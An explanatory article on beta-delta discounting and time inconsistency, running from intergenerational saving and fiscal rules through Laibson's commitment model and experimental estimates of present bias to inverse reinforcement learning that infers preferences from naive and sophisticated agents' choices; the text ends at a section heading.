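# Quasi-hyperbolic (beta-delta) discounting and inferring the preferences of time-inconsistent agents

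## Saving between generations: the 1968 model and its use on short-termism

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, or β-δ (beta-delta) discounting, is a model of how people weigh the present against the future. The parameter δ slightly reduces a benefit's value for each further period of delay, and these reductions compound. The parameter β reduces the value of everything that is not immediate by a fixed proportion, whether the wait is a day or a century. When β is below 1, people make patient plans and drop them when it is time to act, a pattern economists call time inconsistency. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to study how much each generation saves for those after it. In 1997 David Laibson applied it to the successive selves of one person, which is how most economists now know it. Since 2016, artificial intelligence researchers have also worked on the reverse problem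 of inferring what people value from choices they may regret.

### Why exponential weights keep plans stable

A discount function gives the weight that a person now places on utility (satisfaction, on a numerical scale) received after each length of delay. Immediate utility has weight 1. Under exponential discounting the weights run 1, δ, δ², δ³ and so on, so each further period of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Over long spans, the size of that proportion has a large effect. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1995) calculated that one unit of money fifty years from now is worth 0.61 today at an interest rate of 1%, 0.14 at 4%, and less than 0.01 at 10%. The United States government officially used the 10% rate for twenty years. Arrow remarked that at that rate nobody would take much interest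 in cutting carbon emissions unless someone predicted a catastrophe.

Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had instead asked whether the plan a person judges best today will still look best next year if nothing unexpected happens. He first distinguished two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight, its calendar date and its distance from the present. Champagne on 26 September may matter more because that day is a birthday, or less because it is a long way off. Weight based on the date stays the same as the day approaches, so only weight based on distance, which changes every day, can upset a plan.

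Strotz proved that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it only if the weights on future dates fall exponentially with distance, which he called the "harmony case". In 1956, a decision about how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 depends on the ratio of the weights at one and two years' distance. In 1957, the same decision depends on the ratio of the weights at zero and one year. If the two ratios are to be equal for every pair of years, each extra year must multiply the weight by the same number.

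The β-δ weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. They break this condition only between now and the next period, where the ratio is βδ. The ratio between any two neighbouring future dates is δ.

Suppose β = 0.6, δ is so close to 1 that a day's ordinary discounting is negligible, and the amounts are in units of utility. A person choosing between 100 now and 110 tomorrow compares 100 with 0.6 × 110 = 66 and takes the 100. If both dates are pushed back by thirty days, the comparison is 60 against 66, so the person plans to wait for the 110. On the thirtieth day the comparison is again 100 against 66, and the person takes the 100 instead. With these amounts, any β below about 0.91 produces this reversal, so even a small bias is enough.

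In Strotz's account, people who foresee that they will break their plans can either bind their later selves in advance or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. People who do not foresee this, whom later writers call naive, keep breaking their plans. Strotz thought that the usual idea of respecting a consumer's own preferences had no clear meaning here, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared the situation to brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each with his own favourites.

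### The game between generations

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied the case in which the individuals really are different people. Each generation t consumes an amount c and judges the whole future by

U = u(c_t) + β[δu(c_{t+1}) + δ²u(c_{t+2}) + δ³u(c_{t+3}) + …].

Phelps and Pollak called the case β = 1 perfect altruism. By their definition, which Fels and Zeckhauser (2008) quote in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, a perfectly altruistic generation trades off its own consumption against its children's exactly as it would trade off any later generation's against the next. When β is below 1, altruism is imperfect. The living give extra weight to their own consumption over that of every later generation, but they discount their great-grandchildren's consumption relative to their grandchildren's only by δ.

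This pattern of weights can arise even when each generation is generous towards its descendants. Fels and Zeckhauser looked at generations that care about their descendants' total wellbeing, which includes the descendants' own concern for those who follow them. When they worked out the weights this implies for each generation's consumption, they found the same pattern, always with β below 1. For instance, suppose a generation puts weight 0.54 on its children's total wellbeing, 0.19 on its grandchildren's, and 0.36 times the previous weight on each later generation's. Its weights on consumption then have β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9.

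Arrow gave the weights an ethical interpretation. Treating all generations alike would, on plausible assumptions, require the living to save at least two-thirds of their income, which Arrow found unacceptable. He proposed that a generation may give itself extra weight while counting all later ones roughly equally. He also cited a survey by Cropper, Aydede and Portney whose respondents valued returns in a hundred years only slightly more than returns in two hundred, a pattern that exponential weights cannot easily produce.

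Each generation decides how much of its wealth to consume and leaves the rest to its heirs, whose saving it cannot control. A rational generation anticipates how its heirs will divide what they receive between consumption and saving. Phelps and Pollak therefore treated saving as a game and looked for an equilibrium, a set of saving rates in which each generation's choice is best for it given what the others do. Assuming that output is proportional to capital and that utility is a power function of consumption, they found an equilibrium in which every generation saves the same constant share. They also showed that this share is too low by the generations' own standards, since all of them would be better off if they raised it together. Each generation would save somewhat more if its successors promised to do the same, but the successors are not yet there to make that promise and will have the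 same reason to save less.

The logarithmic case, in which u(c) is the logarithm of c and wealth grows by a fixed factor between generations, is simple enough to work by hand. Take δ = 0.9 and β = 0.6 for illustration. With logarithms, leaving 1% more wealth raises the consumption of every later generation by 1%, whatever share each of them saves. The living value that at β(δ + δ² + …) = βδ/(1−δ) = 5.4, against a value of 1 for 1% more consumption of their own. They do best to save 5.4 units for each unit they consume, so the share of wealth they save is

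βδ/(1−δ+βδ) = 0.54/0.64 ≈ 0.84.

*Intertemporal Choice Theory*, Laibson's (2018) lecture notes, has the same expression for a single consumer, written as the share consumed. When the living consider how their successors should divide wealth, however, β multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. The living then prefer a ratio of saving to consumption of δ/(1−δ) = 9 to 1, a saving rate of 0.90.

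Suppose a single saving rate s bound every generation, including the living one. Apart from terms that do not involve s, each generation's utility would be 6.4 ln(1−s) + 54 ln s, which is highest at s = 54/60.4, or about 0.89.

| Arrangement | The living save | Their successors save |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation chooses freely | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The living bind only their successors | 0.84 | 0.90 |
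| One rate binds everyone | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Moving from free choice to the common rate cuts the founding generation's consumption by about a third. That generation still gains by its own valuation, as much as if it and every later generation had consumed roughly 10% more. Later generations gain more because they also inherit more, although their consumption is higher than it would have been only from the seventh generation after the founders onward.

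The arrangement still depends on the 0.89 rate being binding. A generation that saves 0.89 while its successors save 0.84 is worse off than if it had saved 0.84 too. Even if its successors are sure to save 0.89, its own best choice is still 0.84.

A family of perfect altruists with δ = 0.84 and β = 1 would save exactly the same share in every generation as the family in this equilibrium. Arrow made the point more generally that, with power utility functions, the equilibrium path looks as though someone had discounted the future exponentially, though no generation does.

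### How a group becomes present-biased

A β below 1 may describe a government as well as a generation, partly because groups can be present-biased even when none of their members is. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, considered people who share one stream of consumption, discount exponentially and differ only in their δ. The group is present-biased if it maximises any weighted average of their utilities that puts positive weight on at least two members with different δ.

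If two members have equal say, one with δ = 0.9 and the other with δ = 0.5, their average weights for years 0 to 3 are 1, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43. Offered 100 now or 140 next year, the pair compares 100 with 98 and takes the 100. Offered the same choice a year further off, it compares 70 with 74 and plans to wait. The patient member would wait in both cases and the impatient one in neither, so only their joint preference reverses. It reverses because the impatient member gives little weight to distant payoffs, which leaves the patient member with more influence over distant choices. At a delay of five years, the two members' weights are 0.59 and 0.03, so the patient member decides almost alone.

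The ratio of each year's weight to the previous year's is 0.70, then 0.76, then 0.81, and it keeps rising towards 0.9. This gradual rise is hyperbolic, and β-δ weights only approximate it because their ratio changes just once, after the first year. Jackson and Yariv showed that when members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a payoff t years away is exactly 1/(1+t).

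*Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version of the result, shows that every method of building a collective utility function is time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous agreement and does not hand the decision to one member. Voting produces cycles instead.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that the theorem depends on a hidden assumption that the group starts afresh at every date, with the same weights on its members as before. A group can keep to its plans if it instead multiplies each member's weight by that member's δ every year. In the example above, the two partners' weights start equal and would stand at 0.64 to 0.36 after one year and 0.95 to 0.05 after five. Millner and Heal defended this shift, which looks harsh on the impatient partner, with the example of twins who split an inheritance at sixty. By seventy the impatient twin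 has spent most of her half. A planner who starts afresh would redistribute some of the frugal twin's savings to her, which few people would think fair.

The same authors concede that governments are different. In their second example, a country finds oil, and the citizens alive at each date decide how much to extract. The voters of 2060 do not feel bound by how much say the impatient voters of 2020 had. Each electorate starts afresh, so present bias plausibly describes what it will do, whether or not one approves. The reply therefore narrows Jackson and Yariv's result but leaves intact the part that applies to public policy.

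There is less experimental evidence than theory. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), subjects chose payments on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the subjects showed present bias and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Millner and Heal objected that the subjects never faced the same decision again at a later date, so the experiment did not show anyone breaking a plan. A field experiment reported by the IGC (2024), a development research centre, comes closer to real groups. In it, 425 female community health workers in Pakistan allocated effort over three weeks, both individually and in randomly formed groups, and the groups were more present-biased than the individuals.

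### Fiscal rules as commitment

If a government is present-biased, a limit on its deficit serves the same purpose as the binding saving rate. But the simple saving game leaves out wars and recessions, when a government may need to spend more than the limit allows. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) models a government that is biased towards current spending and that alone observes how urgent the spending is. A rule cannot simply make an exception for real emergencies, because officials could always claim one and nobody else could check. A tighter limit reduces overspending in ordinary years but leaves the government short of money in bad ones. The best rule balances commitment against flexibility, so it still allows some overspending.

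Countries also affect one another through interest rates. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion in a World Economy* (Halac and Yared, 2018) compares borrowing limits that countries set jointly with limits that each sets alone. Joint limits are tighter when governments' present bias is small and looser when it is large. They are looser in the second case because heavier borrowing raises interest rates, and high rates discourage governments from overspending. A country that sets its own limit ignores its part in keeping rates high.

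A legislature can usually break or repeal a fiscal rule, which is the same problem as in the saving game, where each generation's best choice was 0.84 whatever the others did. Halac and Yared's later paper, *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, assumes this and lets society enforce the rule only through penalties of limited size. Under a condition on how the shocks are distributed, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest feasible penalty for any breach, which does better than graduated fines.

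The saving game also suggests that a present-biased government should be far more willing to pass such a rule if it starts later than if it takes effect this year, because the living most prefer the arrangement that leaves them at 0.84 and holds their successors to 0.90. Strotz thought delay was an advantage. He would let people bind their own future choices if the binding period began a couple of years later, because he thought their judgment was sound at that distance. But when a government's delayed rule is due to start, those in office have the same reason to postpone it again.

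*Second-best national saving and growth with intergenerational disagreement* (Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders, 2014) showed that the bias can run towards the future, rather than towards the present as assumed so far. In the model, young and old are alive together, and the government maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The old care about their children, but the young do not care about the current old. Only the old therefore value their own current consumption, while everyone alive values later consumption. The government again has β-δ preferences over total consumption, but with β above 1. In the logarithmic version, with δ = 0.9 and equal weight on the two groups, β is about 1.38.

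A government like that wants to postpone consumption and expects its successors to want the same. If it can, it will bind them to lower growth, leaving people not yet born worse off. Adding present bias towards future generations lowers β again, and which effect is larger depends on the parameter values. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017) stressed that β in this setting follows from how society shares consumption among those alive, whereas Phelps and Pollak assumed it. Justifying a fiscal rule on behalf of future generations therefore requires evidence of whether the bias is towards the present or the future, which human impatience alone does not establish.

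### Short horizons without inconsistency

Much of what people call short-termism has nothing to do with β. Suppose a minister faces an election in two years, has an even chance of surviving it, and cares only about results that arrive while in office. The minister gives half weight to a project that pays off in year three. That weight was the same last year and will be the same next year, because the drop is tied to the fixed date of the election. This is Strotz's birthday case. The minister is short-sighted but consistent, and never planned to build the project, so a commitment device would not help. A change in incentives would, such as a longer term or credible early measures of progress that voters can reward before the results come in.

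*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) describes a similar case in which company managers give up good investments to raise current earnings, hoping to make the firm look more valuable. Shareholders expect this and adjust for it when they value the firm. Managers still do it, because any manager who stopped would report low earnings to a market that expects inflated ones. Such a manager might well welcome a binding promise not to inflate earnings, so wanting commitment does not by itself prove present bias. The promise would work by changing what the market believes, while the manager's ranking of payoffs at two future dates does not change as those dates approach. Paying managers for results over many years addresses this problem directly, but it would do nothing for a person whose problem is a low β.

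Alternation in office is harder to classify. Suppose a party values public spending at 1 when it is in power and at 0.2 when its rivals are, and has an even chance of governing in any future term. Spending in any future term is then worth 0.6 to it on average. The incumbent therefore weights spending in successive terms by 1, 0.6δ, 0.6δ² and so on, which is β-δ discounting with β = 0.6. No politician's tastes have changed, but successive governments behave just as Phelps and Pollak's generations do, each overspending and wishing the next would not. A deficit limit can therefore benefit both parties. Longer terms would make this conflict less frequent, but whoever governs would still have a reason to spend before handing over.

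## Present bias within one person: Laibson's 1997 model, its variants and its tests

The players in Phelps and Pollak's game were generations. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson kept their formula but made the players a single person at different dates. Economists call these players selves. Each self controls one period's choices and knows that every later self will favour its own present. Laibson also let each self prevent the next from spending part of its wealth, which the generations could not do.

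A commitment device is an arrangement by which people restrict their own later choices. Strotz's examples included Christmas clubs, savings plans that people joined despite poor returns. Laibson argued that many ordinary assets also serve as commitment devices. A pension fund charges a penalty for early withdrawal, and a house takes months to sell. Like the goose that laid golden eggs, such assets pay well over the years but lose much of their value if the owner tries to cash them in all at once. More than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 were illiquid in this sense.

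### Locking money away from the next self

The consumer in Laibson's model can hold two assets, one liquid and one illiquid, with the same rate of return. Liquid savings can be spent at the start of the next period, but the consumer must arrange to sell the illiquid asset, or borrow against it, one period before receiving the cash. In each period the consumer receives a wage and last period's liquid savings, decides how much of this cash to spend, and then divides all remaining wealth between the two assets. Neither holding can fall below zero, so the consumer cannot commit next period's wage in advance. Laibson defended this restriction partly on the grounds that American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty whose only purpose is to make someone keep a promise.

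He then proved that there is exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each self does the best it can from any starting point, given how all later selves will respond. This holds provided that wages do not vary too much. In a simple case with β = 2/3, the highest wage can be up to one and a half times the lowest.

Suppose, for example, that β = 0.6, utility is logarithmic, and there is no interest or ordinary discounting. After spending in period 1, a person has 200 left for periods 2 and 3. The period-1 self wants to spend 100 in each, because β applies equally to both future periods and cancels, as it did between future generations. If all 200 were in cash, the period-2 self would favour its own period, spending 125 and leaving 75. The period-1 self therefore keeps 100 liquid and puts 100 into the illiquid asset, so the period-2 self can spend only 100, although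 it would like to spend more.

So β plays no part in the decision about how much to lock away. It does affect how much the period-1 self consumes, because that self gives current utility full weight and multiplies later utility by β. If the person starts with 300, the period-1 self spends 136 and divides the other 164 equally between its successors, which restrains their overspending but not its own.

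Wages limit what the device can do. Suppose that 120 of the 200 is a wage arriving in period 2 and only 80 is savings. The period-1 self locks up all 80 but cannot lock up the wage. The period-2 self then spends the whole 120, which leaves 80 for period 3. Consumption follows income, even though the person had savings and knew what the wage would be.

Laibson illustrates the model with a consumer whose wages alternate between good and bad years and whose wealth is about three times annual income. With β = 0.6, consumption changes by about 4% when the wage changes by a predictable 10%. In the standard model, someone this rich would use savings to keep consumption steady. Extreme impatience could explain why consumption follows wages, but very impatient consumers would not have built up this much wealth. Laibson's model allows for both the wealth and the swings in consumption, because β governs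 the spending of cash while δ governs how quickly people run down their illiquid wealth.

It also predicts that people treat different kinds of wealth differently. The consumer immediately spends all of a small cash windfall but at first spends none of a small gain in the value of the illiquid asset. The economist Richard Thaler had collected evidence that people quickly spend a work bonus but hardly react when their shares rise, which he attributed to separate mental accounts. In Laibson's model, the difference arises because earlier selves have deliberately kept the present self short of cash.

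### The cost of instant credit

The illiquid asset stops protecting anyone once its owner can borrow against it on the spot. Laibson calculated the long-run effect for an economy that grows by 2% a year, in which capital earns 36% of output and loses 8% of its value annually. While commitment is possible, the interest rate is 4.0% and the capital stock is 3.00 times annual output, whatever the value of β. With instant credit and β = 0.6, the steady state satisfies

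0.6R + 0.4e^0.02 = 1.04,

where R is one plus the interest rate. This gives an interest rate of 5.3%. People save less, so capital becomes scarcer until its return rises to that level, which happens when the capital stock is 0.36/(0.0532 + 0.08) ≈ 2.70 times output.

The current self likes being able to spend more with instant credit but dislikes that every later self can do the same. For β = 0.6, the dislike is stronger, and the consumer would need a one-time payment worth 9.0% of a year's output to accept instant credit. The figure is 1.6% for β = 0.8 and zero for β = 1. Someone with a β close to zero would welcome instant credit, because the chance to spend almost everything at once would outweigh the drawback of later selves' spending. The model contains no emergencies, so these estimates leave out the main benefit of ready cash.

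Laibson suggested that credit cards had helped to lower saving in the United States. The share of families with a general-purpose card rose from 16% in 1970 to 54% in 1989. Personal saving averaged 7.3% of disposable income from 1946 to 1984 and 5.3% over the following decade. But Laibson noted that households received more of the national income as cash in the 1980s, which would have raised spending without any change in credit.

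Laibson admitted four weaknesses in the model. Its consumers always spend at least their wages, so it does not explain how they became wealthy. They also never have any money left in the bank after shopping, though he thought that adding a need for emergency cash would correct this prediction. Finally, the model omits both willpower and the help that people get from marriage, work and friends in keeping to their plans.

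### Naive and sophisticated people

Laibson's consumer is sophisticated, meaning that each self correctly predicts what later selves will do. A naive person has the same preferences but wrongly expects later selves to follow the present plan. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin compared the two using a task that a person must do exactly once.

In their example, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the utility lost by missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses. There is no ordinary discounting, and β = 1/2 for the two present-biased people. A time-consistent person writes the report in week 1, when the least utility is lost.

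The naive person compares a cost of 3 now with half of 5, or 2.5, and decides to write the report next week. In week 2 they compare 5 with 4, and in week 3 they compare 8 with 6.5. Waiting looks better each time, so they have to write the report in week 4 and miss the best film.

The sophisticated person works backwards. In week 3 they would put the report off, because losing 13 a week later feels like losing 6.5, which is less than the 8 they would lose immediately. Waiting in week 2 therefore means losing 13 in week 4. That still feels like 6.5, which is worse than losing 5 immediately, so they will write the report in week 2. Knowing this, they can safely see the first film.

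Now suppose that the person has a coupon for just one of the four films, so the same numbers are immediate rewards. The time-consistent person waits for the best film. The naive person plans to do the same, but takes the 8 in week 3 because it exceeds half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees taking the 8 in week 3, so waiting in week 2 would be worth only half of 8, and they would take the 5. Waiting in week 1 is then worth only half of 5, so they take the 3.

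| Person | Report, with costs of 3, 5, 8, 13 | Film, with rewards of 3, 5, 8, 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Week 1, at a cost of 3 | Week 4, for a reward of 13 |
| Sophisticated | Week 2, at a cost of 5 | Week 1, for a reward of 3 |
| Naive | Week 4, at a cost of 13 | Week 3, for a reward of 8 |

Self-knowledge makes people act sooner in both examples, which helps with the report and hurts with the film. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that in this kind of problem a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same β. They also showed that a β only slightly below 1 can do great harm. Naive people are vulnerable when costs are immediate, because each short delay seems to do little harm but the delays add up. Sophisticated people are vulnerable when rewards are immediate, because they expect to give in later and so give in early.

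A sophisticated person may even act before a time-consistent one would. In another of the examples, a paper written on Saturday or Sunday would be equally good and one written on Friday night would be worse, but the sport on television gets better each day. A time-consistent person writes on Saturday, because the better paper is worth missing that day's match. A sophisticated person knows that on Saturday they would put the paper off until Sunday. They like that even less than writing on Friday, so they write it on Friday night. An observer who saw only the early finish would have no reason to suspect present bias.

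Only sophisticated people have a reason to want a commitment device. In week 1 the sophisticated film-goer would give up the right to use the coupon before week 4, because half of 13 is more than 3. The naive one sees no need to. Demand for commitment is therefore evidence that some people are present-biased and know it, while a lack of demand could mean that people are either consistent or naive.

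### Measuring β

Most early experiments asked people to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. But discounting applies to utility, and people need not spend money on the day they receive it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) pointed out in *Present Bias* that anyone who can borrow and save freely should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates, however impatient they are. Subjects may also choose money today because they doubt that the experimenter will pay them later.

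Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided these problems by asking people when they wanted to do tedious work. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week study and analysed the choices of 80. The jobs were transcribing blurred Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris. In week 1, subjects divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates, so that doing one task sooner might save them half a task later, or one and a half. They made the same choices again in week 2, on the day the earlier work was due. The experimenters then picked one decision at random, and the subject had to carry it out. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so postponing work did not delay payment.

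Subjects assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date when they chose a week ahead and 24.1 when they chose on the day, a fall of 9.3% that corresponds to a β of 0.888. When the same people divided cash payments between dates, the estimated β was 0.974, or 0.988 using only choices with a three-week gap. The latter is statistically indistinguishable from 1. A person's β for effort was almost uncorrelated with their β for money, so a cash experiment would have poorly predicted who puts off work.

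In week 4 the experimenters offered subjects a commitment device that raised from 10% to 90% the chance that their advance choices would count. When it was free, 59% accepted. These people had earlier cut their immediate work by 3.6 tasks on average, against 0.9 for those who refused, as one would expect if people with a larger bias knew about it. But only 9% still wanted the commitment at a price of 25 cents, and 90% accepted it when they were paid 25 cents to do so, so most subjects evidently cared little either way. One possible reason is that people are too optimistic about how much time they will have later, and therefore see no need for commitment. An experiment that Gibson reports in *Why Do We Procrastinate?* had results consistent with such optimism, and they ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency in work tasks.

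Evidence from real savings is also hard to interpret because illiquid assets usually pay higher returns, which gives even naive people a reason to hold them, as O'Donoghue and Rabin noted in their later paper. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin removed this difficulty in a field experiment reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). With a rural bank in the Philippines, they designed an account that paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one but blocked withdrawals until a date or a balance that the client had chosen. They offered it to 710 randomly selected clients, and 202 (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group, even though most of those offered it never opened one. The gain was 411 pesos, about $8. Clients who opened the account also named a savings goal, and Ashraf and colleagues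 acknowledged that this may have produced part of the effect.

Before making the offer, they had asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27.5% were impatient in the first choice and more patient in the second. Women who answered this way were significantly more likely to open the account. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant. Another 19.8% of clients reversed in the opposite direction, so many of the apparently present-biased answers were probably noise too. Oddly, given the Berkeley results, only the questions about money predicted who would open the account, not similar ones about rice and ice cream. Perhaps people with little cash or credit spend money as soon as it arrives, so their choices about money are close to choices about consumption.

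Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies. They estimated β for money at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting, the tendency for some results to be published more readily than others. For non-monetary rewards they estimated it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as food or drink. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, had left more doubt about the difference between kinds of reward. In 220 estimates from one type of experiment, they found that the kind of reward affected the estimates most, but less so after they corrected for selective reporting.

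Laibson's illustrative β of 0.6 lies just below the interval for non-monetary rewards. At β = 0.8, which is inside the interval, instant credit lowers the capital-output ratio in his model only to 2.88. The comparison is rough because a period in his model lasts a year, while experiments usually measure bias toward today or this week. O'Donoghue and Rabin warned that thirty daily decisions, each with a small bias, can make a person look extremely impatient in a model with monthly periods. A β measured for one period length may therefore be wrong for another.

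### Mistakes that look like impatience

O'Donoghue and Rabin also offered a simple argument against exponential discounting. Someone who cares 1% more about today than tomorrow and discounts exponentially would give utility a year away 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026, of the weight they give utility today. Nobody is that impatient, so any noticeable discounting over a day must come from something like present bias.

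The argument assumes that people's choices reflect how much they value the future. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether some of the apparent impatience comes from the difficulty of the arithmetic. They asked subjects to value immediate payments that had been "shrunk" repeatedly, such as $50 reduced by 4% twelve times. The correct answer, $50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64, does not depend on impatience. Subjects undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times, just as they did with real delays. Fitting the β-δ formula to these answers gave a β of 0.85. Individuals' answers in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.34, and subjects who felt sure of their choices about real delays discounted almost exponentially.

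This is a serious problem for any estimate that infers β from how the value of money falls as the delay grows. Enke and colleagues found that it does not affect a design in which subjects choose between the same pair of payments twice, once with the earlier one due now and once with both pushed back equally. The calculation is about equally hard both times, so its difficulty does not explain a change of mind. The Berkeley experiment also compared identical choices made in advance and on the day, so difficulty alone would not explain why subjects moved work away from the present. The pooled estimate for money is less reliable to the extent that it draws on studies that infer β from how value falls with delay.

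### Is β-δ the right curve?

Psychologists had been fitting hyperbolic curves such as 1/(1+kt) to the choices of animals and people long before 1997. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, objected that economists adopted β-δ because it is easy to work with rather than because it fits behaviour best. He cited experiments in which people's preferences reversed even when neither reward was immediate. Many subjects who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. A hyperbola with k = 1.5 per year produces this reversal, since the first pair is worth 20 and 18.2 and the second 7.1 and 10. β-δ cannot produce it, because all four payments lie in the future, so β cancels and both choices depend on whether 50 exceeds 100δ².

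O'Donoghue and Rabin agreed that economists chose β-δ largely because it is tractable, but replied that economists had since come to think it also describes the psychology better, because most of the inconsistency concerns the present moment. When experimenters delay every payment, they often find little departure from exponential discounting, as β-δ predicts and a hyperbola does not. O'Donoghue and Rabin conceded that few studies had compared the two formulas directly. Ainslie's example concerns money, which brings its own problems. The evidence favours β-δ as an approximation for choices between now and later, but does not settle the shape of discounting over longer delays.

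Ainslie's larger complaint was that β-δ models explain self-control poorly when no commitment device is available. In his account, a person who is tempted to drink tonight may treat the decision as a sign of what they will do on every later night. They are then choosing between a series of drinks and a series of clear mornings. Because hyperbolic curves fall slowly at long delays, the distant mornings keep enough value to outweigh the drinks, and the person can resist even with a drink in front of them. This would supply the willpower that Laibson's model lacks. Ainslie acknowledged the drawback that knowing someone's incentives is no longer enough to predict a unique choice. The same person in the same situation may resist or give in, depending on how they expect themselves to behave later.

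## Inferring what an inconsistent person wants: Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016)

Economists use the β-δ model to predict behaviour from preferences, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers preferences from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a computer learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This works for chess, where a win can score 1 and a loss −1, but a reward function for scrambling an egg is much harder to write. In IRL, the computer instead observes what people do and infers a reward function that would explain it.

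Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. They point out that economists had independently developed very similar mathematics to estimate consumers' preferences. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' preferences between routes from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

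### Why random error cannot explain a habit

Any such inference needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The usual one is that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. In the standard softmax formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of α times its expected utility. People choose at random when α = 0 and almost always choose the best action when α is large. If one of two actions is better by one unit of utility, a person takes it 73% of the time when α = 1 and 95% of the time when α = 3.

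Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, objected that many human errors are systematic. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Random error might explain an occasional cigarette, but it poorly explains daily smoking, so the standard method infers that the person likes smoking. If someone smokes on nine occasions out of ten and α = 1, the inferred utility of smoking exceeds that of abstaining by ln 9, or about 2.2. More observations make this estimate more precise but no closer to what the smoker wants. The model may still predict future smoking very well, so checking its predictions would not reveal the error.

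### A model that allows for temptation

Evans and colleagues kept softmax but changed what people maximise. In their model, the probability that an agent in state s takes action a is

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a, d)),

where expected utility is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

U is the utility of the action itself, and d is how far in the future the agent would take it. The second term is the average over the states s′ and actions a′ that may come next. The constant k sets how steeply the agent discounts.

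When the agent acts, d is 0. To plan ahead, it must simulate its later choices. A naive agent simulates the next choice at delay d + 1, with today's weights, while a sophisticated agent simulates it at delay 0, as its later self will make it.

The discount function here is a hyperbola, not β-δ. In the published program, it takes up one line:

`var u = 1/(1 + k*delay) * utility(state, action)`

The β-δ version would be:

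`var u = (delay == 0 ? 1 : beta * Math.pow(delta, delay)) * utility(state, action)`

The rest of the program could stay as it is, although the agents would not always behave in the same way.

### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

The agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop. When she gets close to the shop, she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees what would happen on Alice's route and takes a longer one that avoids the shop. A second branch of the donut shop is slightly closer to the starting point, but neither of them visits it.

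Suppose, for illustration, that a donut is worth 10 and the cafe 22, with k = 2 and no random error. The nearer donut shop is 4 steps from the start and the one on Alice's route is 5. The cafe is 7 steps away by the short route and 9 by the long one.

| Destination | Value from the start | Value one step from the shop on the route |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 10/9 = 1.11 | |
| Donut shop on the route | 10/11 = 0.91 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
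| Cafe, short route | 22/15 = 1.47 | 22/7 = 3.14 |
| Cafe, long route | 22/19 = 1.16 | |

Alice takes the short route expecting a value of 1.47, but outside the shop a donut is worth 3.33 to her and walking on is worth 3.14, so she gives in. Beth knows that the short route would end in a donut, which is worth only 0.91 to her now. The long route is worth 1.16 and the nearer donut shop 1.11, so she takes the long route.

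With β-δ weights and δ close to 1, Alice would have walked on to the cafe. One step from the donut shop, both meals are in the future, so β cancels and she prefers the cafe. She would stop for the donut only if it counted as immediate, for instance because each period covered several steps. Her lapse is the kind of reversal between two future rewards that Ainslie raised as an objection to β-δ, so replacing the line of code changes which lapses the model can explain.

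### From the path back to the preference

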